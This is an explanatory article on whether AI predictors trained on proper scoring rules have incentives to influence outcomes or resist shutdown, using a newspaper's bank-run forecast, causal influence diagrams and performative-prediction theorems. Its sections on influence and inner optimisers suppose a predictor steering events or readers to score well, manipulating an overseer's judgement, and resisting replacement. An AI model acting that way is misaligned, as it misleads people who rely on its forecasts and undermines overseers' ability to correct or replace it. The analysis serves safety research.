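# Shutdown and influence incentives in predictors trained on proper scoring rules

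## What is a predictor trained on a scoring rule, and why is it called goal-free?

A predictor is an AI system that answers questions only with probabilities or other estimates. A newspaper might ask one how likely a bank is to suffer a run, in which so many depositors withdraw their money at once that the bank cannot pay them. The newspaper prints the answer, and depositors read it while deciding whether to withdraw their savings. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses this as an example of a forecast that can affect the event it describes.

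Researchers in AI safety have long discussed predictors as a less dangerous alternative to AI agents, which take actions in pursuit of a goal. On this view, a predictor has no goal. But developers train it by scoring its answers against what then happened, so we can ask, as we would of any system with an objective, whether it would score better by changing the outcome or by preventing people from switching it off.

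### How a scoring rule grades a forecast

Statisticians call the grade a score, a number that depends on the prediction and the outcome. If a higher score is better, a loss is the score with its sign reversed, so a lower loss is better. The literature uses both conventions. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) treat the score as a penalty and acknowledge that such a rule should really be called a loss function.

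An episode lasts from when a question is asked to when the prediction is scored. For the newspaper's question, that might be a month. Developers already train language models this way. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model reads a prompt about a future event and gives one probability, and its reward for the episode depends on whether the event happened.

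Write *p* for the reported chance of a run, and *y* for the outcome, which is 1 if the run happens and 0 if it does not. The quadratic rule, usually called the Brier score after the man who proposed it in 1950, is

S(p, y) = −(p − y)²

The logarithmic rule, which goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1952, is

S(p, y) = log p if y = 1, and log(1 − p) if y = 0

Oesterheld and colleagues note that the logarithmic rule is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers minimise when they train large language models to predict text. Chatbots are built on these models.

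Brier was after a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". To see what that requires, let *q* be the chance of a run as the forecaster believes it to be. The expected score of reporting *p* is then

S(p, q) = q · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · S(p, 0)

and the rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every *p* and *q*. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when *p* = *q*, so that any departure from the forecaster's belief costs something.

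Many rules that look sensible fail this test. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) discusses a linear rule, under which the forecaster's score is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. The table compares that rule with the other two when the true chance of a run is 0.8 and the report has no effect on the bank.

| Reported chance | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected linear score |
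|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.170 | −0.526 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | −0.160 | −0.500 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | −0.170 | −0.545 | 0.74 |
| 1.0 | −0.200 | −∞ | 0.80 |

Under the Brier rule, a forecaster that reports 0.8 misses by 0.2 four times in five and loses 0.04 each time. One time in five it misses by 0.8 and loses 0.64. That averages to −0.16. Reporting 0.9 cuts the usual loss to 0.01 but raises the occasional one to 0.81, and the average drops to −0.17. The linear rule pays for exaggeration all the way up to certainty. A little algebra gives the general form for the Brier rule:

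expected score = −q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

Only the squared term depends on the report, and it vanishes when the report is honest.

Gneiting and Raftery describe this property in terms of incentives: a forecaster whose best judgement is *q* has no incentive to report anything else. An incentive in this sense is a feature of the objective, and it exists whenever some behaviour would raise the expected score, whether or not any trained system shows that behaviour.

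### The case that such a system has no goals

The proposal to build such AI systems is older than today's language models. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) discuss what they call an Oracle AI, which does not act in the world except by answering questions. They did not think this made it safe, and they analysed and criticised various methods of controlling one. Their definition limits what the system can do, so a system that has its own goals but can only communicate through text would still satisfy it. Oesterheld and colleagues have a stronger idea in mind when they suggest proper scoring rules as an objective for oracles, namely that an oracle makes forecasts and does not autonomously pursue goals at all.

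The most developed defence of that stronger idea comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, whose design for a predictor is called Scientist AI. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the system to "a selfless idealized and platonic scientist", and to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes honestly predicting what agents will do from being an agent that picks its predictions to influence outcomes. It calls a predictor disinterested when it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about.

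*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) offers a test based on symmetry for whether an objective gives a system a stake. A goal-directed system prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. The paper argues that a classifier trained on log likelihood, which is the logarithmic rule, has no such preference because its objective follows naturally from making observations. A classifier whose designers put double weight on one class does have one. In the bank example, doubling the weight on runs would move the best report from 0.8 to about 0.89, even if nobody ever read it. Under the ordinary rule, swapping the labels "run" and "no run" leaves every expected score unchanged.

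The argument is right that the rule treats a run and its absence alike, but the expected score still depends on how predictable the outcome is. By the formula above, an honest forecaster under the Brier rule has an expected score of −q(1 − q), which is −0.25 when a run is as likely as not and close to 0 when a run is nearly certain or nearly impossible. This makes no practical difference for a forecaster that cannot affect the bank, because it cannot change *q*.

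### What the proof of honesty assumes

Once depositors read the forecast, it can affect the true chance, *q*. The proof of honesty holds *q* fixed while comparing different reports, so it does not cover this case. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that earlier work on scoring rules assumed that predictions do not influence the events they predict.

Suppose the chance of a run stays at 0.8 if the newspaper prints 0.8, but printing 0.99 would frighten enough additional depositors to raise the chance to 0.99. Both forecasts are honest and accurate, in the sense that each matches the chance of a run after it is published. Propriety alone therefore gives no reason to prefer 0.8, and 0.99 has the better expected Brier score, about −0.01 against −0.16. (In the version of the bank example that Oesterheld and colleagues use, three different forecasts would each prove accurate once published.) An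 influence incentive is an incentive to change the outcome rather than describe it.

Defenders of the goal-free view acknowledge that a proper score can reward influence. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup, who can forecast accurately by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game. Fornasiere and colleagues say that even in their own design, an estimator that accounts for its own effects may have an incentive to select outputs that make its estimates come true, but they hold that the right training can remove the problem. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, were more pessimistic about oracles in general, and expected most of them to have a motive to gain more control over the world even though they can only answer questions. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what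 it takes to keep this incentive from mattering.

A less noticed assumption is that the forecaster always receives a score. The proof ranks reports only on the condition that the outcome is observed and scored. If the newspaper switches the system off halfway through the month, there may be no score, in which case the inequality that defines a proper rule does not apply.

Developers face a mild form of this problem whenever a model fails to produce a usable answer. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* describes two ways of handling it. One assigns a reward of −1, the worst possible Brier score. The other assigns −0.25, the score for a report of 0.5, to keep training stable. A forecaster that knows the true chances never expects less than −0.25 from an honest answer, so neither penalty gives it a reason to withhold one. An overconfident forecaster could gain from garbling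 its output under the milder penalty. Propriety does not determine the size of the penalty, so the developers had to choose it. Similar choices determine whether the objective contains a shutdown incentive, meaning an incentive to make interruption or switching off more or less likely.

### The score, the training and the trained system

We can calculate what a score rewards by writing down how the outcome depends on the answer and finding the answer with the highest expected score. This calculation doesn't require any actual predictor to exist, so showing that a score would reward a panic is far from showing that a particular predictor will cause one.

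What training selects for depends on the scores that versions of the system actually earned. Suppose the newspaper's developers train only on past bank runs. Those outcomes were fixed before the system gave any answer, so training could not have favoured an answer for frightening depositors. Causing a panic would still improve the published forecast's score, but training has never rewarded the system for doing so. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents mainly on the negative Brier score, uses resolved questions in this way. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses the same reward, but its agents forecast future events and learn from the real outcomes, in one experiment over eight consecutive days. Those forecasts could influence the outcomes if people read them and acted on them.

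Training can also fail to optimise the score for reasons unrelated to influence. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models trained on outcomes for long enough risk drifting towards predictions near 0% or 100%, which a strictly proper rule penalises on average. The bank example suggests how this could happen. On any question where the run occurred, a report of 0.9 loses 0.01, while a report of 0.8 loses 0.04. Only the questions where no run occurred offset this advantage, and a model that trains repeatedly on the same limited set of questions can learn their outcomes instead of the probabilities. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a related fault, in which rewarding a model on one realised outcome can teach it reasoning that rationalises that outcome.

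All strictly proper rules have the same best report, but *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) argues that they can give different learning signals when the data are finite and the training method compares a group of answers to the same question. In the table, for example, the Brier rule penalizes 0.7 and 0.9 equally, while the logarithmic rule penalizes 0.9 more. The rule as coded can also differ slightly from the rule in the proof. *AlphaBet* notes that its logarithmic score is no longer exactly proper once the implementation sets a minimum probability. Where forecasts affect outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues find that several learning procedures settle at or near an answer that is accurate after publication, even where a different answer would have scored higher.

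A network with an excellent record on past bank runs might simply compute estimates, or it might have acquired something like an aim of scoring well. Both kinds of network would give the same answers about past bank runs, and their answers would differ only once the newspaper began to publish. Bengio and colleagues discuss the second possibility as an inner optimiser, a process inside the network that pursues ends its training objective never rewarded. They argue that predictors able to sustain a harmful plan are rare at every level of loss, and that training which gives no credit for consequences does not directly favour them. They acknowledge that this argument rests on assumptions about the training process.

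A goal could also come from the training text instead of the score. Bengio and colleagues suggest that systems trained to predict human text may learn to imitate human drives, including self-preservation. If they are right, the newspaper's predictor might resist replacement because it had learned from that text how people respond to the threat of being replaced, even though the scores for its bank-run forecasts had never rewarded resistance.

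## How can a causal diagram show whether a score rewards influence?

The newspaper's staff could probably only guess how strongly depositors react to the forecast, which determines whether printing 0.99 scores better than printing 0.8. They are more likely to know who reads the forecast and what the developers grade it against. A causal influence diagram is a graph that shows what affects what, without any numbers, and it is often enough to tell whether a score could reward influence at all.

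Decision analysts first used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict the behaviour of machine learning systems trained to optimise an objective.

### Nodes, arrows and information links

A diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node, usually drawn as a square, represents what the system chooses. For the newspaper's predictor, this is the probability it reports. A utility node, usually a diamond, represents what the system is meant to maximise, which here is the score. Everything else is a chance node, including the bank's accounts, the mood of its depositors, and whether a run happens.

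An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. Arrows into the decision node are called information links because they show what the system can observe when it answers. If the predictor reads the bank's accounts, an information link goes from the accounts to the report. A rumour that the predictor hasn't heard has no link to the report, although it may well have an arrow to the run. The arrows can never form a loop, so a predictor cannot observe a run that its own report helps to cause.

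A full model gives each chance or utility node in the graph a rule that computes its value from the nodes pointing to it and from random noise. The decision node has no rule until a policy supplies one by giving an answer for everything the system might observe. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

### Defining an incentive to control the run

Suppose the predictor can report only 0.8 or 0.99 and depositors react as before. The best report under the Brier rule is then 0.99, with an expected score of about −0.01. If the developers still grade the report of 0.99 but the depositors behave as though the newspaper had printed 0.8, the expected score falls to about −0.196. The forecast of 0.99 therefore scores well because of the panic it causes.

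*Agent Incentives* turns this comparison into a definition. Write *U* for the utility, *X* for some variable in the diagram, and *o* for what the system observes. Let X_d be the value that *X* would take if the decision were *d*, and let U(X_d) be the utility when *X* takes that value but everything else follows from the system's actual decision. There is an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy, some decision *d* gives

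E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

In other words, if the system could choose its effect on *X* separately from all its other effects, that choice would change its expected utility. If depositors never see the forecast, the chance of a run is 0.8 whatever the predictor reports, so its best report is 0.8. Both sides of the formula then equal −0.16, and there is no incentive.

The definition excludes side effects. Even if alarming forecasts sell more newspapers and every optimal policy therefore raises sales, the predictor has no incentive to control sales unless they affect its score.

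The definition is also a little broader than "incentive to change the outcome" suggests, because it includes cases where the predictor can do best by leaving the outcome alone. Suppose that printing 0.9 would prompt the government to guarantee deposits and so cut the chance of a run to 0.5, while printing 0.8 would leave the chance at 0.8. Of these two reports, 0.8 has the better expected score, and it leaves the bank alone. The predictor still has an instrumental control incentive on the run, because the expected score for reporting 0.8 would drop from −0.16 to −0.34 if depositors reacted as they would to a 0.9. An instrumental control incentive on the run therefore means that the predictor's effect on the run matters to its score.

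Under an earlier, even broader definition, a system had an "intervention incentive" on any variable it would gain from setting at will. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that a chess program would always have such an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even with no means of causing it. Similarly, a predictor would score better if the central bank made runs impossible, because the outcome would then be easy to forecast. But this is relevant to the predictor's behaviour only if its forecasts can affect the central bank.

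### The path test

Checking the definition directly requires the full model, but *Agent Incentives* proves that the graph alone is enough to tell whether an incentive is possible. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if the arrows lead from the decision to *X* and from *X* to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one model with that graph has the incentive.

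The test is sound, meaning that if there is no such path, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers. If no path leads from the decision to *X*, *X* takes the same value under every decision, so replacing it with X_d changes nothing. If no path leads from *X* to the utility, the replacement may change *X* but not the utility. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal.

The test is also complete, meaning that every path it finds could carry an incentive. For any path that leads from the decision through *X* to a utility node, we can build a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, each later node on the path copies the one before it, and any other utility nodes are constant. The only optimal decision is then 1, which gives a utility of 1 from that path. If *X* had behaved as though the decision were 0, that utility would have been 0. Since we can build such a model for any graph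 with a path, no sharper test is possible without more information than the graph contains.

### Three diagrams for a predictor

In the first example, developers train a predictor on historical bank runs. The report and the recorded outcome each have an arrow to the score. There is no arrow from the report to the outcome, because the outcome was already settled. The path test therefore shows no incentive to influence the outcome.

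Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, argue that such a system keeps acting as if its answer had no effect on the outcome, even after deployment, when the answer may have an effect. They call the utility of a deployed system "a kind of fiction", since its parameters may be frozen and it may receive no score at all. On their account, the diagram of the system's training is the one to use for predicting its behaviour.

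The picture changes if developers publish the forecast and grade it against what happens next. This adds an arrow from the report to the run:

report → run → score

The path test now shows an incentive to influence the run. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* gives the example of a system predicting that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If people trust the system enough, the company may quickly go bankrupt, making the prediction accurate and earning the system full reward.

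For a question-answering system whose reader acts on the answer, it helps to draw the reader as well:

answer → reader's action → state of the world → score

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, analyse this case with a simpler diagram, in which the answer affects the world directly. Their example is a trader who asks for next week's price of a share. Trading on the answer could make it wrong when it would otherwise have been right or, as with the predicted bankruptcy, could make it come true. They conclude that the system has an incentive to influence the world with its answer, and that one of the main safety benefits of question-answering systems, their limited influence, may be smaller than people assume.

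Drawing the reader as a separate node shows that the incentive extends to the reader's action, because that action lies on the same path. Modellers can split or merge nodes this way as long as the causal relationships stay correct.

A chance node can only represent a reader who reacts in a fixed way. But depositors who know how the developers score the predictor might start to discount its more frightening forecasts. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) describes multi-agent influence diagrams, which give such people their own decision and utility nodes. The single-decision path test was not designed for these diagrams.

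### What deleting an arrow would take

The path from a published forecast to its score has two arrows, and removing either would remove the incentive.

Developers can remove the arrow from the report to the bank run by asking only about outcomes that are already settled, or by hiding the answer from anyone who could affect the outcome. Asking about the past removes the arrow reliably but doesn't help a newspaper that wants a forecast. Secrecy is harder to guarantee, because one employee who sees the forecast and tells friends at the bank would restore the arrow.

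Deleting the arrow from the run to the score means never letting the results of published forecasts affect the predictor. It isn't enough to switch off the algorithm that adjusts the network's parameters. Suppose the developers have several saved versions of the network, publish forecasts from each, and keep the version with the best record. A version whose forecasts cause panics could win, so the path is back, even though the developers might not think of this choice as training. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude this in their design for Scientist AI, which forbids choosing among saved versions by the error they show after deployment. (The counterfactual oracle, a predictor that is scored only when nobody reads its answer, has one arrow or the other missing on every occasion.)

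Developers can also change what the score depends on. *Agent Incentives* considers a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. The system could earn more by making users' opinions more extreme and their clicks easier to predict. The paper proposes rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model of the user's original preferences would predict, so that changing the user's mind earns nothing. But the model has to describe the user as they were before the recommendations. If its training data come from users whom earlier posts had already changed, the reward will reflect some of that influence.

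### Keeping the path but not crediting it

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise this remedy in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They define delicate variables as those that are vulnerable to deliberate manipulation and hard to write a reward for. Examples include a person's political beliefs and, in some cases, the price of an asset. Under their proposal, the system can still affect a delicate variable but is not rewarded for doing so.

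The developers first choose a default action. They estimate what value the delicate variable would have had under that default, and then score every possible action as though the variable had that value. If *Z* is the delicate variable, *a* the action and *b* the default, then up to a constant the objective is

utility of *a*, with *Z* as it would have been under *b*

In the bank example, let *Z* be the run and let the default be to print nothing. If the chance of a run is 0.8 when nothing is printed, reporting 0.8 has an expected score of −0.16 and reporting 0.99 has an expected score of −0.196. Printing 0.99 would still start a panic, but the training no longer rewards it. The objective also stops rewarding accuracy about the real outcome. If printing 0.8 raised the chance of a run to 0.9, the best report would still be 0.8, and readers would have a forecast of what would have happened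 if nothing had been printed.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three defaults for the delicate variable. The simplest is to freeze it at its current value. That would not work here, because no run has started when the newspaper asks its question, and the predictor would be rewarded for always reporting zero. The other two are to simulate what would happen under some trusted policy, or to use a rule for how the variable normally changes.

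A simulated agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts illustrates the effect. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent with the path-specific objective, scored as though the person were still on the path, takes the long path and collects 1. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short path. It therefore still responds to the delicate variable, the person's position, but does not use it as a means to an end.

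A second experiment used simulated readers whose interest in a topic grew whenever a recommender showed it to them. Training periodically replaced the least successful recommenders with copies of the most successful, which rewarded shifting readers' tastes. Path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in tastes, without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

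Removing the incentive therefore makes a system safe only if the variable is also stable, meaning that ordinary behaviour is unlikely to disturb it. Banks may not be stable in this sense, since an honest forecast of 0.8 could frighten depositors into a run even though training never rewarded the predictor for causing one.

The counterfactual is also hard to estimate. Over several time steps, experiments generally cannot identify path-specific effects without further assumptions, such as those that hold inside a simulator. Estimation is easier for a single forecast, because the newspaper could publish nothing in some randomly chosen months and count the runs.

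### What the diagram leaves out

The path test can show that an incentive is possible, but not how large it is. The graph is the same whether printing 0.99 raises the chance of a run to 0.99 or by only one in a million. *Understanding Agent Incentives* acknowledges that the graphical approach can overestimate incentives, because for some numerical values there is no incentive even where a path exists. It cites a mathematical result showing that such exceptions are rare for a related graphical test, and suggests that something similar probably holds for incentives. Even if exceptions are rare, many of the incentives that do exist could be too small to matter.

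Systems that differ in important ways can also have the same causal diagram. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), one diagram fits both an agent with a safety layer and a baseline agent without it, because the layer changes the rules inside the nodes but not the arrows between them.

The definition compares optimal policies, and real training may not find one. A predictor might have an incentive to cause panics but never discover that they improve its score. The incentive also doesn't establish what a system is trying to do. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) treats intention, which concerns why an agent chose its policy, as a separate concept, but shows that the same kind of graphical test applies to both.

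This gap matters for the claim that a predictor trained on historical data will keep acting as if it cannot affect outcomes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to study how systems answer questions about things their developers cannot observe. In its main example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports that include temperature and rainfall but not sunshine. The developers cannot check an answer about sunshine directly, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score.

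A system that predicts which answers the evaluators would accept can then do as well in training as one that honestly reports its beliefs. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. They state that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. The theorem concerns honesty, not influence, but it is a reason to be careful about inferring a deployed system's behaviour from its training diagram.

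A diagram can also contain several decisions. If the newspaper publishes a forecast every week, for example, an early forecast might make later outcomes easier to predict. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards an action for everything that follows it, with a method that rewards only the current step and an overseer's judgement of where it will lead. Ordinary training creates control incentives over all later states and rewards. The paper's method removes the control incentives over later steps but leaves an incentive to manipulate the overseer's judgement.

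The experiments in *MONA* also show that an arrow can easily return. When the overseer's approval depended on actual outcomes, agents could again learn harmful multi-step plans. *MONA* also notes that removing the arrow only stops training from encouraging this behaviour and does not guarantee that the behaviour is absent.

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) uses a graphical test for the related question of whether the best rule for one decision depends on the rule chosen for another. If this week's best forecast depends on how the predictor will answer next week, developers cannot analyse the two forecasts separately.

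All of these results depend on the graph being correct. *Agent Incentives* observes that a system's designers often know many of the arrows because they chose the objective and the inputs, but they did not choose how the world reacts to a forecast. Leaving out the arrow from the report to the run amounts to claiming that no change in the report would affect the bank. The newspaper could test this claim by randomly varying whether it publishes. A clear difference in the number of runs would show that the arrow exists, but no difference would show only that any effect was too small for the experiment to detect.

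## How much can a proper scoring rule reward changing the outcome?

If the newspaper's experiment did find a difference, how much the predictor could gain from it would depend on how the chance of a run changes with the forecast, which a causal diagram doesn't show. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the problem to twentieth-century social scientists such as Merton, Morgenstern and Simon, who asked how far anyone can predict social events that the prediction itself can influence.

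### The model

Oesterheld and colleagues describe the response with a single function. A forecaster, which may be a person or an AI system, reports a probability *p*. Publishing the report makes the chance of the event f(p). The forecaster knows the function *f*, the newspaper does not, and the forecaster picks the report with the highest value of

S(p, f(p))

Unlike the constant *q* in the proof of honesty, f(p) depends on the report. If the forecaster is unsure about anything else, such as whether a rumour will spread, f(p) is the forecaster's average probability over the possibilities.

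The model is a special case of one in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which studies machine learning models whose predictions change the data. In one example, a bank predicts that an applicant may default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss once its own effect on the data is counted. It calls a model performatively stable if no other model would have a lower expected loss on the data the first model brings about, with that data held fixed.

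Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster's report p is stable exactly when f(p) = p. Such a report is called a fixed point, and it is still accurate after its own effect on the outcome is counted. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty, because readers can learn little from a forecast that may be far from f(p).

If *f* is continuous, it has at least one fixed point. The resulting chance cannot be below a report of 0 or above a report of 1, so the chance must equal the report at some value from 0 to 1. The fixed point is unique if changing the report always changes the chance by at most a constant fraction, less than 1, of that amount.

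Without continuity, there may be no honest report. Perdomo and colleagues give an example that would fit a government with a strict rule for rescuing banks. The government rescues the bank and prevents a run if the forecast probability of a run is above 0.5, and the run is certain if the forecast is below 0.5. No forecast on either side of 0.5 can be accurate, and the forecaster does best by reporting 0.5.

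### A bank that responds in a straight line

Oesterheld and colleagues mostly work with the quadratic score, which for any number of outcomes is

S(**p**, **q**) = 2 **p** · **q** − |**p**|²

Here **p** lists the reported probabilities and **q** the true ones. **p** · **q** is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |**p**|² is the sum of the squared reported probabilities. With two outcomes, the score equals 1 plus twice the Brier score, so the two scores rank reports in the same order.

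Suppose the chance of a run moves in a straight line around a fixed point of 0.6:

f(p) = 0.6 + α(p − 0.6)

The slope α measures the forecaster's influence. At a slope of 0.25, adding ten percentage points to the forecast adds two and a half to the chance of a run. Putting this function into the quadratic score gives

expected score = 0.52 + 0.4α(p − 0.6) − 2(1 − 2α)(p − 0.6)²

An honest report of 0.6 scores 0.52. If α is positive, moving slightly above 0.6 raises the score, because the gain is proportional to the distance moved and the loss is proportional to its square. The table gives the best report for several slopes.

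| Slope | Best report | Resulting chance | Error | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.6125 | 0.0375 | 0.5225 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.536 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.84 |

At a slope of 0.5, the forecaster does best by reporting that a run is certain, even though one month in five would then pass without one. Between slopes of 0.5 and 0.8, the error shrinks from 20 points to 8, because the forecaster cannot report more than 1 and its greater influence brings the chance of a run closer to that report. More influence can therefore come with a smaller error. At a slope of 0.8, the forecast is off by 8 points but raises the chance of a run by 32.

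The gain from misreporting is small when influence is small. At a slope of 0.25, the best report (0.65) scores only 0.0025 higher than the honest one (0.6). If developers tested one predictor that always reported 0.65 and another that always reported 0.6, each in its own set of months, they would need about 80,000 months of each before the difference in average score exceeded twice its standard error. An incentive to misreport exists at that slope, but a predictor trained on noisy outcomes might never learn to do it.

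Chan (2022) had already derived a general formula for the best report in this straight-line model in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. The forecaster overstates the chance if the fixed point is above one half and understates it if the fixed point is below one half, which makes the outcome more predictable in both cases.

The direction reverses when people react against a forecast. Chan considers an election in which the favourite's supporters stay at home if a forecast makes victory look certain. Suppose the favourite has a 0.8 chance of winning after a forecast of 0.5, and this chance falls towards 0.5 as the forecast approaches certainty. Under Chan's formula for the fall, an accurate forecast would be about 0.73. The best report under the Brier rule is about 0.68, which gives the favourite an actual chance of 0.76. By understating the favourite's chance, the forecaster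 keeps some supporters voting and makes the result easier to predict.

### Why the honest report almost never wins

Both examples follow from one equation. Under the quadratic rule with two outcomes, a best report that lies strictly between 0 and 1 must satisfy

p − f(p) = f′(p) · (p − ½)

where f′(p) is the slope of *f* at the report. To see why, start from an accurate report of 0.6 and raise it slightly. Because the rule is proper, a tiny misreport costs almost nothing. But the higher report also makes a run a little more likely, which helps any forecaster who has already called a run more likely than not. The forecaster should keep going until the growing cost of inaccuracy cancels that benefit.

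At a fixed point, the left-hand side of the equation is zero. The right-hand side is zero only if the report is exactly one half or a small change in the forecast has no effect on the outcome at that point. Either would be a coincidence if the forecast influences the outcome at all.

Oesterheld and colleagues generalize this in their Theorem 2 to any twice differentiable strictly proper rule and any number of outcomes. If *f* is drawn at random from a smooth distribution over possible responses, then with probability 1, no fixed point that gives every outcome a positive probability is also the best report. The theorem doesn't cover reports of certainty, which can be both accurate and optimal. It also doesn't apply to a forecast that nobody reads, because its assumptions give zero probability to the forecast having exactly no effect. Even when the best report isn't a fixed point, its error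 may be too small to notice.

Their Proposition 1 shows that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem. For any such rule and any report in which no outcome is certain or impossible, they construct a response whose only fixed point is that report, but under which a different report scores better.

The construction begins with a world in which every forecast makes itself accurate, so f(p) = p. An honest forecaster's expected score then depends only on the probability it reports. Under the quadratic rule, 0.9 scores 0.82 and 0.6 scores 0.52. If the event's probability is then pulled slightly towards 0.6, so that a report of 0.9 leads to a probability of 0.87, the only fixed point is 0.6, but a report of 0.9 still has a higher expected score, about 0.77. The score changes gradually as the pull increases, so 0.9 always scores higher if the pull is weak enough. The same argument works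 for every strictly proper rule, because in the original world some other accurate forecast scores higher than 0.6 or whichever fixed point is chosen.

### How far off the best report can be

Theorem 3 limits the error. For a best report, under some conditions of smoothness,

error ≤ (sensitivity of *f*) × (reward for a shift in the chances) ÷ (penalty for a small misreport)

Sensitivity is the slope of the true chance with respect to the report, or its equivalent for several outcomes. The reward is how fast an honest forecaster's expected score changes as the true chances change, and the penalty is how sharply the score falls as a report moves away from the truth. Under any given rule that satisfies the conditions, a forecast with less influence has a smaller maximum error.

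For a yes-or-no question under the quadratic rule, the error is at most half the slope. In simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues, the worst cases reached this limit for slopes up to 0.5, and the largest error declined at steeper slopes.

The logarithmic rule limits the error more tightly, to about 0.22 times the slope. In the bank example with a slope of 0.5, the best report is about 0.82 and the resulting chance is about 0.71. The error is 11 points instead of 20 because reporting certainty under the logarithmic rule risks an infinite loss. At a slope of 0.25, the two rules give almost the same best report.

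To test more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random rules for how a forecast affects the outcome of a question with five possible answers. For each answer, they randomly drew the distribution that would result if the forecaster declared that answer certain. Any less certain forecast led to an average of these distributions, weighted by the forecast's probabilities. They stopped 52 cases that took more than two minutes to solve, leaving 948.

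Inaccuracy here is the square root of the summed squared differences between the reported and resulting probabilities. The mean was 0.100, and the quartiles were 0.0419, 0.0759 and 0.138. For example, a forecaster who overstates the probability of one answer by seven percentage points and understates another by seven has an inaccuracy of about 0.1. By the same measure, the best report was on average 0.152 away from the fixed point, farther than it was from the resulting probabilities, because the forecast had also moved those probabilities.

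Inaccuracy correlated somewhat more strongly with the fixed point's distance from an even spread over the five answers (0.41) than with the sensitivity of the response (0.31). This fits the equation for two outcomes, in which the incentive to misreport is zero at a probability of one half.

These numbers are for forecasts that strongly influence the outcome. The regression line that Oesterheld and colleagues report implies an average sensitivity of about 0.56, so a change in the forecast could move the outcome by more than half the size of that change. Few published forecasts are likely to have that much effect. Oesterheld and colleagues call their experiments toy models and treat the results as an initial estimate of how far off predictions can be for a given amount of influence.

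### Choosing among accurate answers

So far each response has had only one fixed point. In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, depositors' fears reinforce each other, and the chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so any of these forecasts would prove accurate if printed. The newspaper could print 0.1 and leave most depositors calm, or print 0.9 and make a run very likely.

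Suppose reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be accurate if made. The expected quadratic score for an accurate report of *q* is 1 − 2q(1 − q), which is 0.82 for both 0.1 and 0.9 but only 0.52 for 0.6. A forecaster that maximizes its expected score would therefore never choose 0.6, even if it were restricted to accurate reports.

This preference for confident answers comes from propriety. Under a proper rule, the honest report earns the highest expected score for each true chance *q*. Each fixed report's expected score is a straight line in *q*, so the honest score follows the highest line at each *q* and can only bend upwards. An accurate forecast that lies between two others must therefore score below at least one of them under any strictly proper rule. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the equivalent for any number of outcomes. Redesigning the rule can reduce misreporting on yes-or-no questions,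 and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) combines proper rules with conditional forecasts for a similar purpose. But a strictly proper rule applied directly to the published forecast still ranks accurate forecasts by expected score.

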